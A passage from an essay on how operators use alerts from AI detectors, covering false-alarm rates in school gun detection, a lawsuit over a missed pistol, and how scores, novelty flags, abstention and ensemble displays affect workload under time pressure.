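A detector can raise thousands of alerts even with an extremely low false-alarm rate per image. If 7,000 cameras each supplied one image a second for ten hours a day, the detector would score 252 million images daily. At one false alarm per ten million images, staff would get about 25 false alarms a day. Weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched another school in the district after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County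 high school*.

In January 2025, the same company's detector failed to flag the attacker's pistol in a school shooting in Nashville, and an injured survivor later sued the company, as the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen* (2026). The survivor claims that Omnilert knew or should have known that its detection depended on the camera's position, the distance, the lighting and how visible the weapon was. The absence of an alert from such a detector shows at most that no camera had a clear view of a gun, and someone in the building could still have one.

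### Time pressure, a second task and another source

Few researchers have compared the four displays under different workloads, so most of what follows is inference from experiments on one display at a time.

A probability takes little time to use if the operator already has a threshold in mind. Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants at most 25 seconds per mission, and the confidence labels did not slow them down overall. Participants took longer, and found the work more demanding, when the aid was labelled only "somewhat" confident. If operators react to scores the same way, they will spend less time on near-certain scores than on less certain ones, even when a near-certain score is wrong because the input is unfamiliar. They could revise the odds by consulting another source of evidence, but they may see no reason to.

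A novelty flag gives operators a reason to check, but it is of little use when they have no time to check or nothing else to check. They then need a default agreed in advance, such as "do not launch" or "order the scan". Flags are more disruptive when operators have a second task, and how disruptive they are depends partly on their form. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots detected conflicts better with spoken alerts than with visual ones and tracked equally well with both. In the second, which had more alerts, the spoken ones seemed to disrupt tracking slightly. Sound is therefore best kept for rare flags.

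Abstention creates the most work because the operator has to decide without a prediction. A system that abstained on 5% of a million inputs would leave 50,000 cases for operators to decide. An operator busy with another task might neglect them, and even clinicians with no second task missed more treatments when a system withheld its predictions.

One mode in the subway study reduced work by doing the reverse. The system hid every bag it judged safe and showed a person only those it judged dangerous. At 90% accuracy, participants trusted this mode the most. But the operator would never see a novel weapon that scored near 0.

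Disagreement among an ensemble's models takes longer to interpret than a single number. If adding one level to an alert can disrupt a pilot's tracking, showing five separate scores could well disrupt it too. The extra time may be worthwhile if the operator can consult other evidence, as the medical experts did when an AI recommendation conflicted with their first decision. Without other evidence, the operator can only guess which models are right in a three-to-two split. A display for busy operators could give one warning when the models' log-odds are far apart and show the separate scores on request.

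The choice of display can matter less when checking is easy. Du and colleagues' participants looked at the images more often than they needed to, partly because they found the tracking dull, and this helped all three groups detect threats about equally well. In a crisis, though, a second source may become useful too late. A flag prompting Petrov to check the ground radars would have helped only if his superiors could wait until a real missile would have come into the radars' view.
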